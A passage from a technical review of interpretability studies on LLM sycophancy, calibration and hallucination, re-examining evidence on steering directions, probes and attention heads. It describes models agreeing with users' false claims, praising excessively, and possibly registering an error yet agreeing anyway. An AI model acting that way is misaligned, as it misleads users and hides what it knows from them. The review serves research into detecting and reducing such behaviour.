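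The alignment between confidence and accuracy also depended on what the prompt asked for. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, so the model had not yet written any reasoning. The combined task itself is a more likely cause.

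### Confidence in the next token

Other components regulate token probability. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how a small group of last-layer neurons, called entropy neurons, does this in models of up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons have unusually large output weights, but they write in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits.

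Entropy neurons work through the normalisation step just before the logits, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose this step scales the stream to length 1, and the preferred word's logit then exceeds its only rival's by four times the stream's first number. A stream of (2, 0) becomes (1, 0), so the gap is 4 and the preferred word has a probability of 98%. If an entropy neuron adds (0, 2), the stream becomes (2, 2), which is normalised to (0.71, 0.71). The gap falls to 2.8 and the probability to 94%, but the preferred word stays the same.

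One such neuron in GPT-2 Small became more active when a passage repeated itself and the next word was easy to predict. Holding the neuron at its earlier level reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so it normally hedges against confident errors. Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which shift predictions towards or away from each word's overall frequency.

Entropy neurons are an unlikely source of overconfident numbers. They can change the probability of the "9" in "99% certain", but they rarely change which digit is most likely. They may have more effect on whether a model agrees with the prompt. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that silencing them made models switch from a fact they had learned to a conflicting claim in the prompt. A user's false claim is also part of the prompt, but those tests did not involve a user pressing the model to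 agree.

In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce confident errors by silencing attention heads in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured confidence as the highest probability the model gave to any option in a multiple-choice question. After sorting answers by correctness and by whether confidence was at least 0.5, they estimated which heads each group depended on. Their method silences eight or ten heads, chosen from those that support confident errors and those that don't support confident correct answers.

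The improvement was small. In Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the expected calibration error was 0.049, compared with 0.057 for temperature scaling, a difference within the variation between runs. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, so it never changes the chosen answer.

In the same experiment, silencing all the heads that supported confident errors, and no others, reduced accuracy to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Silencing a random set of the same size reduced it to 21%. The heads that supported confident errors therefore appear to include many that the model needs to answer questions at all.

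### How far overconfidence separates from hallucination

Token probability has to be closely tied to the choice of answer, because it measures the strength of the preference that produces the answer. Stated confidence is less closely tied to that choice. In Gemma 3 27B, steering and patching at the position where the model chose the first token of its answer had no effect on its later confidence rating.

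Zhao and colleagues looked for the circuit that retrieves the answer in Qwen2.5-3B, using the same questions and method as for the confidence circuit. The two circuits shared three of their top ten components, which is well above chance, but late feed-forward blocks may contribute to almost any task. A connection's importance in one circuit was almost unrelated to its importance in the other (cosine 0.004). In this model, then, largely separate processes pick the answer and produce the statement of confidence.

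The reporting process still takes the answer as its input, so an error in the answer can affect the stated confidence. In an associated hallucination, such as naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, the model may judge that the false answer fits the question as well as a true one would. A faithful report of that judgement would be overconfident because of the same false association that produced the hallucination. In other cases, the model's activations contain a better estimate than the number it states. Correcting the reporting stage could fix this mismatch, including any inflation that reward training has added, but it would leave the false association in place.

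## Whether sycophancy is itself one mechanism

If a model produces factual sycophancy, opinion sycophancy and praise through different mechanisms, each could relate differently to hallucination. A model that agrees that 18 − 12 is 5 states a falsehood, so its internal signals of truth and knowledge could affect whether it agrees. Those signals may not affect whether it calls the user brilliant.

### Agreement and praise

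In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues had users make right and wrong claims about sums and simple facts, and sorted the answers into four groups:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeats the user's claim** | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| **Differs from the user's claim** | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

They kept a question only if the model reliably answered it correctly when the user offered no opinion. The right answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as any alternative, even when they reworded the question, and at least 80% of 50 sampled answers had to be correct. They also set a limit on the entropy of the model's answers.

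To study praise, the researchers added remarks such as "You are brilliant" to some responses. The user was a mathematics professor asking about arithmetic problems such as 18 − 12, so the praise was clearly excessive.

The researchers then computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour from activations at the end of the response. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. A classifier using early layers confused the two kinds of agreement 46% of the time, but it mistook only 38 of 20,000 agreeing responses for disagreement. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, but the directions partly realigned from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

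Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two kinds of agreement separately. But a single agreement signal combined with a truth signal could produce the same geometry. Suppose one number in the activations is $a$ when the answer repeats the user's claim and $-a$ when it doesn't, and another is $t$ when the answer is right and $-t$ when it is wrong. If the four groups are equally large, the difference-in-means directions point along $(a, -t)$ for sycophantic agreement and $(a, t)$ for genuine agreement, so

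$$\cos = \frac{a^2 - t^2}{a^2 + t^2}$$

The length of $t$ is about 7% of that of $a$ when the cosine is 0.99, and about 93% when it is 0.07. The directions could therefore diverge just because the truth signal grows with depth, which would fit the earlier finding that truth directions become reliable only in the middle layers. Sycophantic agreement would then be ordinary agreement with a wrong answer rather than a separate process.

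The sycophantic responses also had to come from templates, because the unsteered models almost never endorsed a wrong claim in this dataset. The directions may therefore partly reflect how a model represents sycophantic text rather than what leads it to write such text.

Steering tests this more directly. For each direction, Vennemeyer and colleagues divided the change in the target behaviour by the change in the other two:

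| Direction | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 23.1 | 26.3 | 6.8 |
| Genuine agreement | 17.2 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Praise | 22.4 | 11.5 | 36.8 |

The ratios for agreement are weaker evidence than they appear. Before steering, the models agreed with practically every correct claim and almost no wrong ones. Steering towards agreement in general could therefore only increase sycophantic agreement, and steering away from agreement in general could only reduce genuine agreement. The researchers tried these two interventions. The praise result is more convincing, because steering towards praise could have made the models accept wrong claims but barely did.

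A harder test used 2,451 questions based on common misconceptions, without the knowledge filter. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation (sycophantic agreement) in 49.8% of cases and with true claims (genuine agreement) in about 6%. Steering against sycophantic agreement reduced it by 4.5 percentage points and genuine agreement by only 0.2. The relative reductions were closer, at about 9% and 3%, because genuine agreement was already rare. Steering against genuine agreement produced a relative reduction of about 15% and barely changed sycophantic agreement.

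These results suggest two behaviours that can be adjusted separately, but the behaviours could still share signals. Steering along $(a, t)$ would push the model both to agree with the user and to answer correctly. These effects would reinforce each other when the user is right and oppose each other when the user is wrong.

How separate praise is from agreement may also depend on what the model praises. To measure praise during steering, Vennemeyer and colleagues had the model complete the words "you are". Their later study, *Sycophantic Praise*, found that most excessive praise is about the user's work or ideas, not the user personally. Praising an argument is closer to agreeing with it than praising a person is, so praise and agreement might overlap more than these experiments suggest.

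### Facts and opinions

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divided agreement into factual and opinion sycophancy. In their conversations, the user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion, and a scripted assistant reply corrected the claim or took a more neutral position. The user then objected without giving a reason, for example, "That's not correct." The model being tested replied next, and GPT-5 judged whether the model had given in.

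The researchers trained probes on one type of sycophancy and tested them on both:

| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

*The figures are AUROCs.*

Steering gave similar results. In Gemma, the opinion direction changed the rate of factual sycophancy by up to 64 percentage points, almost as much as the factual direction did (68 points). In Llama, the factual direction changed it by 22 points and the opinion direction by only 11. The opinion direction changed Llama's rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual direction changed it by 19. The two steering directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama.

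So the answer may differ between models, but Gemma may appear to use one mechanism for facts and opinions partly because its wording is similar in both cases. A classifier given only the text of Gemma's replies had an AUROC of 0.97 for facts and 0.91 for opinions, almost matching the probes. In the published examples, Gemma gives in on a fact with "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and on an opinion with "You're right to push back." A direction that promotes such phrases could transfer well in both experiments, regardless of why Gemma gave in. The text classifier did less well on Llama's replies (0.88 and 0.84), so Llama's probes were less likely to be relying on wording alone.

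Although Gemma's directions for the two were similar, it gave in 74% of the time on facts and 26% on opinions, among replies that GPT-5 could classify. Something besides what the two have in common must therefore affect how easily each occurs. Behaviours with different directions can still share some components, since Pandey found that opinion agreement uses many of the same heads as factual agreement.

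Treating factual and opinion sycophancy separately helped somewhat in Llama. Baez and colleagues could reduce factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% with one combined direction before too many replies became unclassifiable. Separate directions reduced the rates to 9% and 7%. Some improvement was likely anyway, because two adjustable strengths allow more combinations than one. Still, a link between hallucination and factual sycophancy in Llama would be weak evidence that hallucination is also linked to opinion sycophancy.

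### Three modes of agreement

People may agree with someone to be kind, to gain approval or to avoid a fight. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for corresponding modes of sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B. They wrote a system prompt for each, describing a person who values harmony, one who seeks social rewards and one who fears confrontation. A fourth prompt described a balanced and honest person. Under each prompt, the model responded to 948 situations, such as a manager asking for approval of a misleading report.

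The three modes produced similar text. A language model was asked to identify the source of each response from five options, one of which was an anti-sycophantic prompt. It was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Linear probes, however, separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

This perfect score is weak evidence about sycophancy. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had responded, and every example of a mode contained the same system prompt, so a probe only needed to detect which system prompt the model had read. Four fixed system prompts describing different hobbies would probably have been just as easy to separate. In much of their analysis, the researchers subtracted the activations for the honest prompt, which removes the effect of the situation but leaves the difference between the system prompts.

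Jain and colleagues recognised this problem and wrote 80 more scenarios without a personality description. New probes distinguished the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 and 100% at layer 22. But each mode now had its own kind of situation: a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, a chance of promotion or some other reward, or an angry opponent. The probes could have detected these situations rather than the modes themselves.

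Transfer between the two sets is a better test. Probes trained on the personality prompts scored 35% on the new scenarios at layer 18, close to the 33% expected from guessing. After the researchers standardised each set of activations separately, accuracy rose to 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22. The probes therefore detected something common to the descriptions and the situations, but it could be the general topic of warmth, ambition or conflict, which a model would represent even if it didn't give in.

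The intervention results point more towards shared mechanisms. Removing the directions specific to a mode had less than 7% of the effect of removing the layer's whole output. Of 96 attention heads tested, 26 mattered considerably more for the harmony-seeking mode than for the others, and none was specific to either of the other modes. The paper's detailed results describe a largely shared set of heads, although its abstract refers to "distinct attention circuitry".

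The modes grew out of an earlier proposal that sycophancy is a composition of personality traits. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, used HEXACO, a model of human personality with six broad traits. They suggested that adding and subtracting trait directions might reproduce different kinds of sycophancy. Agreement aimed at social advantage, for example, might be

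$$v_{\text{flexibility}} + v_{\text{liveliness}} - v_{\text{fairness}}$$

The evidence for this is preliminary. In Llama and Qwen models with at most 3 billion parameters, the sycophancy direction was most similar to the direction for extraversion. It also resembled the direction for honesty-humility, which is odd because the HEXACO personality model describes people who score low on that trait as flatterers. The researchers had not yet tested whether adding the trait directions together makes a model sycophantic. A direction also doesn't have to resemble the sycophancy direction to affect sycophancy, since role-based steering vectors can reduce it while being largely independent of that direction.

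### A stated answer and a bare objection

The form of the user's pressure may matter more than the personality behind the response. Chen and colleagues, who traced sycophancy to a small set of early heads in Llama-3.1-8B, tested whether those heads worked in other kinds of conversation. They compared the ten most important early heads in each case with those from their original multiple-choice questions:

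| User's message | Top heads in common | Correlation of effects |
|---|---|---|
| States a wrong answer to an open question | 8 of 10 | 0.85 |
| Rejects the model's answer and states another | 8 of 10 | 0.73 |
| Describes a wrong answer without naming it | 8 of 10 | 0.86 |
| Asks "Are you sure?" without suggesting an answer | 4 of 10 | 0.27 |

The heads therefore carry the user's choice of answer even when the user only describes it. In one case, the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element instead of naming it.

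When the user merely expressed doubt, several other heads became important. Probes could decode the original correct answer from some of them, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. The two lists of ten heads still shared four, far more than the average of about 0.2 expected for two random lists of ten from the 544 early heads.

A model that adopts the user's answer can take it from the conversation, but one that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" has to come up with a new one itself, as it does when it invents a fact. Any mechanism for generating plausible but false answers is therefore more likely to matter in the second case. Chen and colleagues did not compare these heads with those active during hallucination.

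Models also differ in which kind of pressure most often makes them abandon a correct answer. Aamir and Bin Adil challenged correct answers from two small models. Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong answer in 50% of cases after "Are you sure?" and in 38% after an emotional appeal. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 38% and 52%. Llama also withdrew its answer without giving another in 8.2% of all cases, compared with 1.4% for Qwen.

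They combined these and two other forms of pressure when they searched for a single direction that predicted whether a model would give in. The best AUROC on held-out questions was 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, where 0.5 is chance. The results could be this poor because different forms of pressure act through different mechanisms, but also because the models are small or because the researchers read only the residual stream at the end of the prompt.

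### Why separate representations can be hard to change separately

A model may represent sycophantic and genuine agreement differently. Buchan tested whether this makes it easy to remove one and keep the other, using what he calls dual-stance evaluation. A user states a position and, in a separate conversation, the opposite position. Agreement with both reflects deference to the user, while agreement with only one reflects a stable preference or factual knowledge.

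As described earlier, steering Llama-3-8B towards disagreement reduced agreement far more on topics where the model had endorsed both sides than on correct facts. The steering direction overlapped almost equally with the activations for each kind of agreement, so overlap doesn't explain the difference.

Buchan's method makes equal overlap likely because it subtracts the average activations for all agreement from the average for all disagreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues separated agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones, so their method could find directions that distinguish the two.

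Yang and colleagues found that steering models strongly with their sycophancy directions made the models answer "Agree" more often, even on the 100 of 300 test questions where the sycophantic answer was "Disagree".

A simple threshold could explain why equal overlap had unequal effects. Suppose a model agrees if the sum of two numbers is positive. One is the pull of the user's opinion, and the other is the model's assessment when no one is pressing it:

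| Claim | Pull | Assessment | Sum | Sum after steering by −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are better than dogs | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| The Earth is round | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The same push changes the first answer but not the second, because the second had more support. A probe on the assessment could distinguish the two claims perfectly, but adding any fixed vector would still change both sums by the same amount. To reliably change only the sycophantic answer, an engineer would have to use the probe to decide when to steer, or intervene before the two signals combine.

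Buchan did not test this explanation, but it fits another of his results. His original prompt asked the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% without any steering, as it would if the pull disappeared. Moderate steering also reduced agreement with correct facts by 30% under the neutral prompt, compared with 3% under the casual one. This fits too, because without the pull, the Earth claim in the example would be closer to the threshold.

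Buchan suggests two other explanations. The difference may develop only as the model writes its reply, or it may exist in individual attention heads whose signals become mixed in the residual stream. Steering individual heads should be selective only if the second explanation is right. The evidence comes mainly from one model, because the same steering had too little effect on Mistral-7B for a useful comparison.

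When Chen and colleagues silenced certain early heads, sycophancy fell with little loss of accuracy, which gives some support to the explanation based on heads. But they measured accuracy on questions without a user's opinion, so the result can't show whether the model would still follow a user who was right. If the same heads also carry correct opinions, silencing them would make the model ignore useful corrections, including corrections of its own hallucinations.

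## Whether a model registers the error it agrees with

Suppose a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model agrees. It may not have registered the error, or it may have registered it and agreed anyway. In the first case, factual sycophancy resembles hallucination from ignorance, because nothing in the model marks the claim as false. In the second case, it is closer to lying, and a monitor that reads the model's internal signal that the claim is false might catch it.

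A model registers an error, in the sense used here, if its activations distinguish the false claim from a true one during the conversation in which it agrees. It isn't enough for the model to know the correct answer. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a test in which two models had to choose between a true statement and a false one that a user had pressed on them in another conversation. They chose the true statement more than 95% of the time, even when they had given in to the user immediately. Ignorance therefore can't explain most of these cases, but the models may still have failed to use what they knew after the user pressed the false claim.

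### A late override, or an answer that never forms

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, argue that a user's opinion overrides the correct answer in a model's later layers. They tested seven models, most with about 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, adding a user's stated belief in a wrong option. On average, the models chose that option 64% of the time. The models would have got some of these questions wrong anyway, so this figure overstates how often they switched from a correct answer.

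To follow the choice through Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers used the logit lens. This method applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, to see which answer the model would favour if it stopped there. They scored each option $x$ by where its logit $l_x$ fell between the lowest and highest of the four:

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

If the logits are 5, 3, 2 and 1, the second option scores 0.5. In Llama, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct answer began to score higher when the user had given no opinion, and the user's answer began to score higher when the user had given one.

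The word "overridden" doesn't quite fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues themselves observe that when the user has stated an opinion, the model never forms a strong preference for the correct answer. The opinion seems to prevent that preference, so there may be no correct answer for a later layer to override.

The patching experiment doesn't settle whether the model registers the error. Copying Llama's layer-32 activations from a run without an opinion into a run with an opinion reduced agreement by 36%, and copying them the other way raised it to 47%. But layer 32 is Llama's last layer, so copying its activations is almost the same as copying the finished answer.

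*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports something more like an override of the correct answer. When a "board-certified physician" suggested a wrong answer to Gemma-2-9B, the logit lens showed the probability of the correct answer falling sharply at layer 28 while that of the suggested answer rose sharply. Suggestions from less authoritative people produced no crossover. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a user's claimed expertise made almost no difference. Whether a model first favours the correct answer may therefore depend on the model and on how the prompt presents the user.

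The logit lens can also miss information that isn't yet in a form the output step can use. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) looks for this information with probes trained to identify the correct option from activations without pressure, then applied unchanged to activations under pressure. The paper combines the probes with interventions on sparse autoencoder features and on a difference-in-means direction, and concludes that pressure suppresses the correct answer. A fixed probe alone couldn't establish this, because it would also fail if the answer had moved to another direction.

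Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose a third account, besides failing to notice the error and noticing it but giving in. In their account, the model treats the user's claim as evidence and gives it too much weight. Suppose a model's log-odds favour Canberra over Sydney by 2, and the user's claim shifts them by 3 towards Sydney. They now favour Sydney by 1. The model has updated badly, but no separate process has overruled a correct conclusion.

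In support, they report that models also revise their answers in response to outside sources, and do so more when the information seems better supported. Deference to the user persists even when there is no approval to gain, and the components behind it also matter for useful updating. This resembles what psychologists call informational influence, where people conform because they take others' views as evidence, rather than normative influence, where they conform to fit in. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) similarly distinguishes models that yield because they are uncertain from models that yield despite knowing the answer.

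### Heads shared between false statements and mistaken users

Pandey makes the most direct case that models register the errors they agree with. The study compares two tasks built from trivia questions in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy task, a user states an answer and asks, "Am I correct?" In the other task, which Pandey calls factual lying, the model must say whether a statement is true or false. Each task has a version with a wrong answer and one with a right answer, and the two tasks use different questions.

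For each attention head $h$, Pandey measured how much its output at the end of the prompt depended on whether the answer was wrong:

$$I_h = \lVert \bar{o}_h^{\text{wrong}} - \bar{o}_h^{\text{right}} \rVert$$

Here $\bar{o}_h$ is the average vector that the head adds to the residual stream. The lists of highest-scoring heads for the two tasks shared 40–87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. In Gemma-2-2B they shared 13 of 15, compared with about one expected by chance.

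Several checks suggest that this overlap is related to correctness. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task in Gemma-2-2B with another that depended on correctness, there were still 13 shared heads, compared with 5 for a version that didn't depend on it. Pandey also measured how much the answers were affected by individual connections from one head to another or to the output. Across 275 connections in Gemma-2-2B, the effects on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.993. Results were similar in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

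The overlap was less consistent across models when Pandey ranked heads by the effect of patching each one individually, which is a better test of what they do. The two tasks shared 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is well above the 0.2 expected by chance, but far too few to make up a common circuit.

Agreement with opinions also gave weaker overlap. Pandey reports that all three tasks shared 51 to 1,755 times as many heads as expected by chance. The factor of 51, in Gemma-2-2B, reflects only 4 shared heads out of 15, and it is large because three random lists would almost never have a head in common. The direction for opinions was also nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors (absolute cosine below 0.14), and silencing the shared heads had small effects that differed in sign between models. Jain and colleagues found a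 similar mismatch between heads and directions, in that their reward-seeking mode had no attention head of its own but had the most compact set of directions.

### Conversations in which the model gives in

Pandey concludes that models "register the error and agree anyway". The overlap between heads doesn't establish this, because both tasks compare wrong claims with right ones, although in the sycophancy task a user makes the claims. A model that corrected every mistaken user would also need to tell wrong claims from right ones, so it could show the same overlap.

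Some of the models rejected nearly every wrong claim. In one of Pandey's tests, Phi-4 agreed with only 1% of them and Llama-3.3-70B with 3.5%. Gemma-2-2B agreed with 28%, so it would have rejected about 144 of every 200. An average over all 200 therefore mostly reflects cases where the model corrected the error. Showing that a model registers an error it agrees with requires finding the signal in the conversations where it agrees.

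Qwen3-8B provides some evidence that a model can register an error while agreeing with it. It agreed with every wrong claim in the test set, but its activations differed between wrong and right claims. A probe trained on that difference also separated false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85.

But Qwen3-8B may have had a fixed tendency to say yes in these formats, whether or not a user was involved, rather than deferring to the user. It was also right on only 50% of the true-or-false questions, which is what a model would score by always answering "true".

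Pandey also used the logit lens to check whether later layers override a correct answer. At each layer, Pandey took the average log-odds of the right answer in conversations where the model resisted and subtracted the average in those where it gave in. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 and fell to 8.9 by the final layer. In Llama-3.1-70B, it was largest at the final layer. Pandey interprets Gemma's earlier peak as a sign that the model detects the error and then overrides that detection.

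However, a large difference in the middle layers means that the model was already processing the two sets of conversations differently by that point. For example, the log-odds of the right answer might be 10 when the model rejects the error and −10 when it agrees with it, in which case the model never favoured the right answer in the second set. If the model detected errors equally well in both sets and overrode some of those detections in later layers, the difference should start small and grow.

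Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, tested for a signal in the replies themselves. They trained a truth probe on neutral questions about whether a claim was correct, then applied it while the model explained whether a user's wrong answer was right. Their measure is the probe's score for the true claim under neutral conditions, $T$, minus its score for the explanation, $F$:

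$$H = T - F$$

If the model represents its own argument for the user's answer as false, $F$ should fall and $H$ should rise. $H$ distinguished sycophantic replies from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.73 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.55 in Qwen3-1.7B. The results were similar on the subset of questions where the probe indicated that the model recognised the true answer.

These results are weak evidence that Gemma registers the error and very weak evidence that the other two models do. As a baseline, the researchers used the probabilities of the two possible verdicts, which gave AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.50. An AUROC below 0.5 is still informative, because reversing the ranking turns 0.45 into 0.55. The reversed baseline would therefore have done as well as the probe in Qwen.

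### What happens when the heads are silenced

When Pandey silenced the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model's agreement with wrong claims rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore help the model contradict a mistaken user, but other parts of the model can judge the same kind of statement without them.

That is evidence against one form of sharing, in which both tasks depend on these heads, because silencing them should then have damaged both. The heads are active in both tasks, but in this model only resistance to the user depends on them. It would also help to know whether silencing them makes the model agree more often with correct claims. If it does, the heads might simply promote the word "no". Pandey's analysis gives some reason to suspect this, because in Gemma the direction shared by the two tasks promotes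 words such as "neither" and "none" at one end and "yep" and "agreed" at the other.

The effect varies between models. Silencing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B lowered agreement by 61 percentage points instead of raising it. Its true-or-false accuracy stayed at 50%, but this is not very informative because it was already at chance. Strength-matched random heads had most of the same effect in Mistral-7B, but not in Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.3-70B. The shared heads shifted the log-odds by 3.9 in Gemma, compared with 0.6 for the matched heads, and by 4.6 in Llama, compared with 0.2.

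In the 70-billion-parameter models, the shared heads were not necessary. Replacing the outputs of all 57 in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages raised agreement by only 3.5 points, indistinguishable from the effect of replacing random heads. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, since other components may carry the same signal when these heads don't. Two other results fit that explanation. Copying the heads' activations from runs with correct claims shifted the model's answers, and removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised agreement by 10.5 points.

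At this scale, the evidence favours a direction that many components can write to, rather than a small circuit. But Pandey did not compare the sycophancy and false-statement directions in the 70-billion-parameter models, so we don't yet know whether sycophancy and false statements share that direction.

None of these experiments examines facts that the model itself invents. In Pandey's "lying" task, the model judges a statement that someone else supplied, so the shared heads could at most connect sycophancy with errors a model makes despite knowing the correct answer.

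### The signal after training against sycophancy

Pandey also examined whether training that makes a model less sycophantic removes the signal. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same base model but different post-training:

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong claims | 39% | 3.5% |
| Top heads shared with the false-statement task | 57 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
| Agreement after removing the sycophancy direction | 49.5% | 30.5% |

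Agreement with wrong claims was less than a tenth as frequent in Llama-3.3-70B as in Llama-3.1-70B, but most of the shared heads remained. Removing the "sycophancy direction" made both models agree with wrong claims more often, so despite its name, the direction helps them resist. The effect was larger in the newer model, where agreement rose by 27 points. Pandey describes these results as post-training masking the circuit without removing it. A simpler description is that the newer model makes better use of the signal. Even without the direction, Llama-3.3-70B was less sycophantic than Llama-3.1-70B was with it, so post-training must have changed something else too.

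In a second experiment, Pandey controlled the training directly, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 1,000 pairs of responses. DPO trains a model to favour one response over another. Half the pairs rewarded correcting a user who was wrong, and half rewarded agreeing with a user who was right. A control version shuffled which response the training favoured.

Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Probes trained on the sycophancy task still worked about as well on false statements, with the AUROC going from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Shuffled training changed the AUROC by at most 0.002.

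Training against sycophancy didn't destroy the signal, so this result is useful for anyone who wants to monitor it. The result is weaker evidence about whether the untrained model registers errors and agrees anyway. A model had to treat wrong claims differently from right ones to earn the reward, so the training favored keeping the signal whether or not the untrained model registered errors.

### Truthful steering and resistance to doubt

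Genadi and colleagues concluded that truthfulness and resistance to deference depend on different mechanisms, which seems to contradict Pandey's conclusion. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA and then challenged the answers with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 51.7%. Steering selected attention heads away from sycophancy reduced these rates to 34.4% and 25.0%. Steering the same heads in random directions gave 45.1% and 42.7%, so about a third of the improvement in Llama could have come from disturbing the heads in any direction.

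They then steered Gemma along the truthful direction from inference-time intervention, a method that shifts attention-head activations towards true answers. Gemma became more accurate both before and after the challenge, but it still abandoned about the same share of its correct answers.

This result may not show a clean separation, because the group of correct answers had changed. Suppose a model first gets 50 of 100 questions right and abandons 20 of those answers, or 40%. Steering then gives it 10 more right answers, which it probably favours only slightly. If it now abandons 17 of the original 50 and 7 of the new 10, the rate is still 24 out of 60, or 40%. The overall rate hides the model's improved resistance on the original 50 questions. Comparing the same questions before and after steering would avoid this problem.

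The researchers also compared the sycophancy and truthfulness directions head by head. The cosine similarity between them averaged −0.22, and 32% of the top 32 heads for sycophancy were also among the top 32 for truthfulness. The researchers suggest that most heads encode "opposing or independent components" of the two behaviours.

The value of −0.22 is negative because Genadi and colleagues labelled sycophantic examples 1 and the others 0, so their direction points towards giving in, while the truthful direction points towards true answers. Reversing the sycophancy direction, so that it points towards resistance, gives +0.22. Truthfulness and resistance are therefore slightly aligned, as expected if they have a little in common.

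The shared heads also exceed chance. Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers of 8 heads, or 272 in all, so two random lists of 32 would have

$$\frac{32^2}{272} \approx 3.8$$

heads in common. The observed 32% is about 10 heads, or 2.7 times as many. If both lists came only from the middle half of the layers, where the sycophancy signal is concentrated, chance alone would give about 7.5. The overlap is therefore real or nearly absent depending on the baseline, and in either case much smaller than Pandey's median of 67%.

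### Why the studies disagree

The studies use the word "sycophancy" for different comparisons:

- Pandey compares wrong claims with right ones, whatever the model replies.
- Genadi and colleagues compare replies that abandon a correct answer with replies that keep it. The user expresses doubt in both cases.
- Ying and colleagues compare answers that the model changed to match an expert user with answers that already matched. The model agrees with the user in both cases.

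These findings could all be right if, as in the earlier example, a model adds the pull of the user's opinion to its own assessment of the claim. Pandey varies whether the claim is true, which changes the assessment. Genadi and colleagues start from correct answers, so the assessment may be similar throughout, and whether the model gives in may depend mostly on the pull. A direction that represents the assessment should resemble a truth direction, but one that represents the pull need not.

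This also helps explain the probe results. Pandey's probes transferred from the sycophancy task to false statements with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. In both tasks they only had to detect that a claim in the prompt was wrong. Ying and colleagues' truth probes had to detect that the model's own answer differed from the one it would have given alone, and scored about 0.55.

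The type of probe can't account for the gap, although Pandey offers it as another explanation. Pandey suggests that probes fitted to the whole residual stream pick up details of one task, whereas difference-in-means directions capture only what the tasks share. But by Pandey's description, the probes behind the high scores were logistic regressions on the residual stream, the same general type that Ying and colleagues used.

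Pandey's transfer score also varied with the model and layer. It was only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while in Gemma-2-2B it was 0.83 at layer 22 and 0.67 at layer 14. Layer 22 is near the end of the model, where activations may already reflect whether the answer will be yes or no. Gemma rejected most wrong claims, so some of the transfer at that layer could come from activations that reflect a "no" answer. Running both comparisons in one model, at the same layer, would show how much of the gap each difference explains.

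Ying and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to whether models agree with claims they register as false, because the model agrees in every example. It suggests that any internal signal that the claim is false lies mostly outside the directions for plain facts.

### Searching for the moment of giving in

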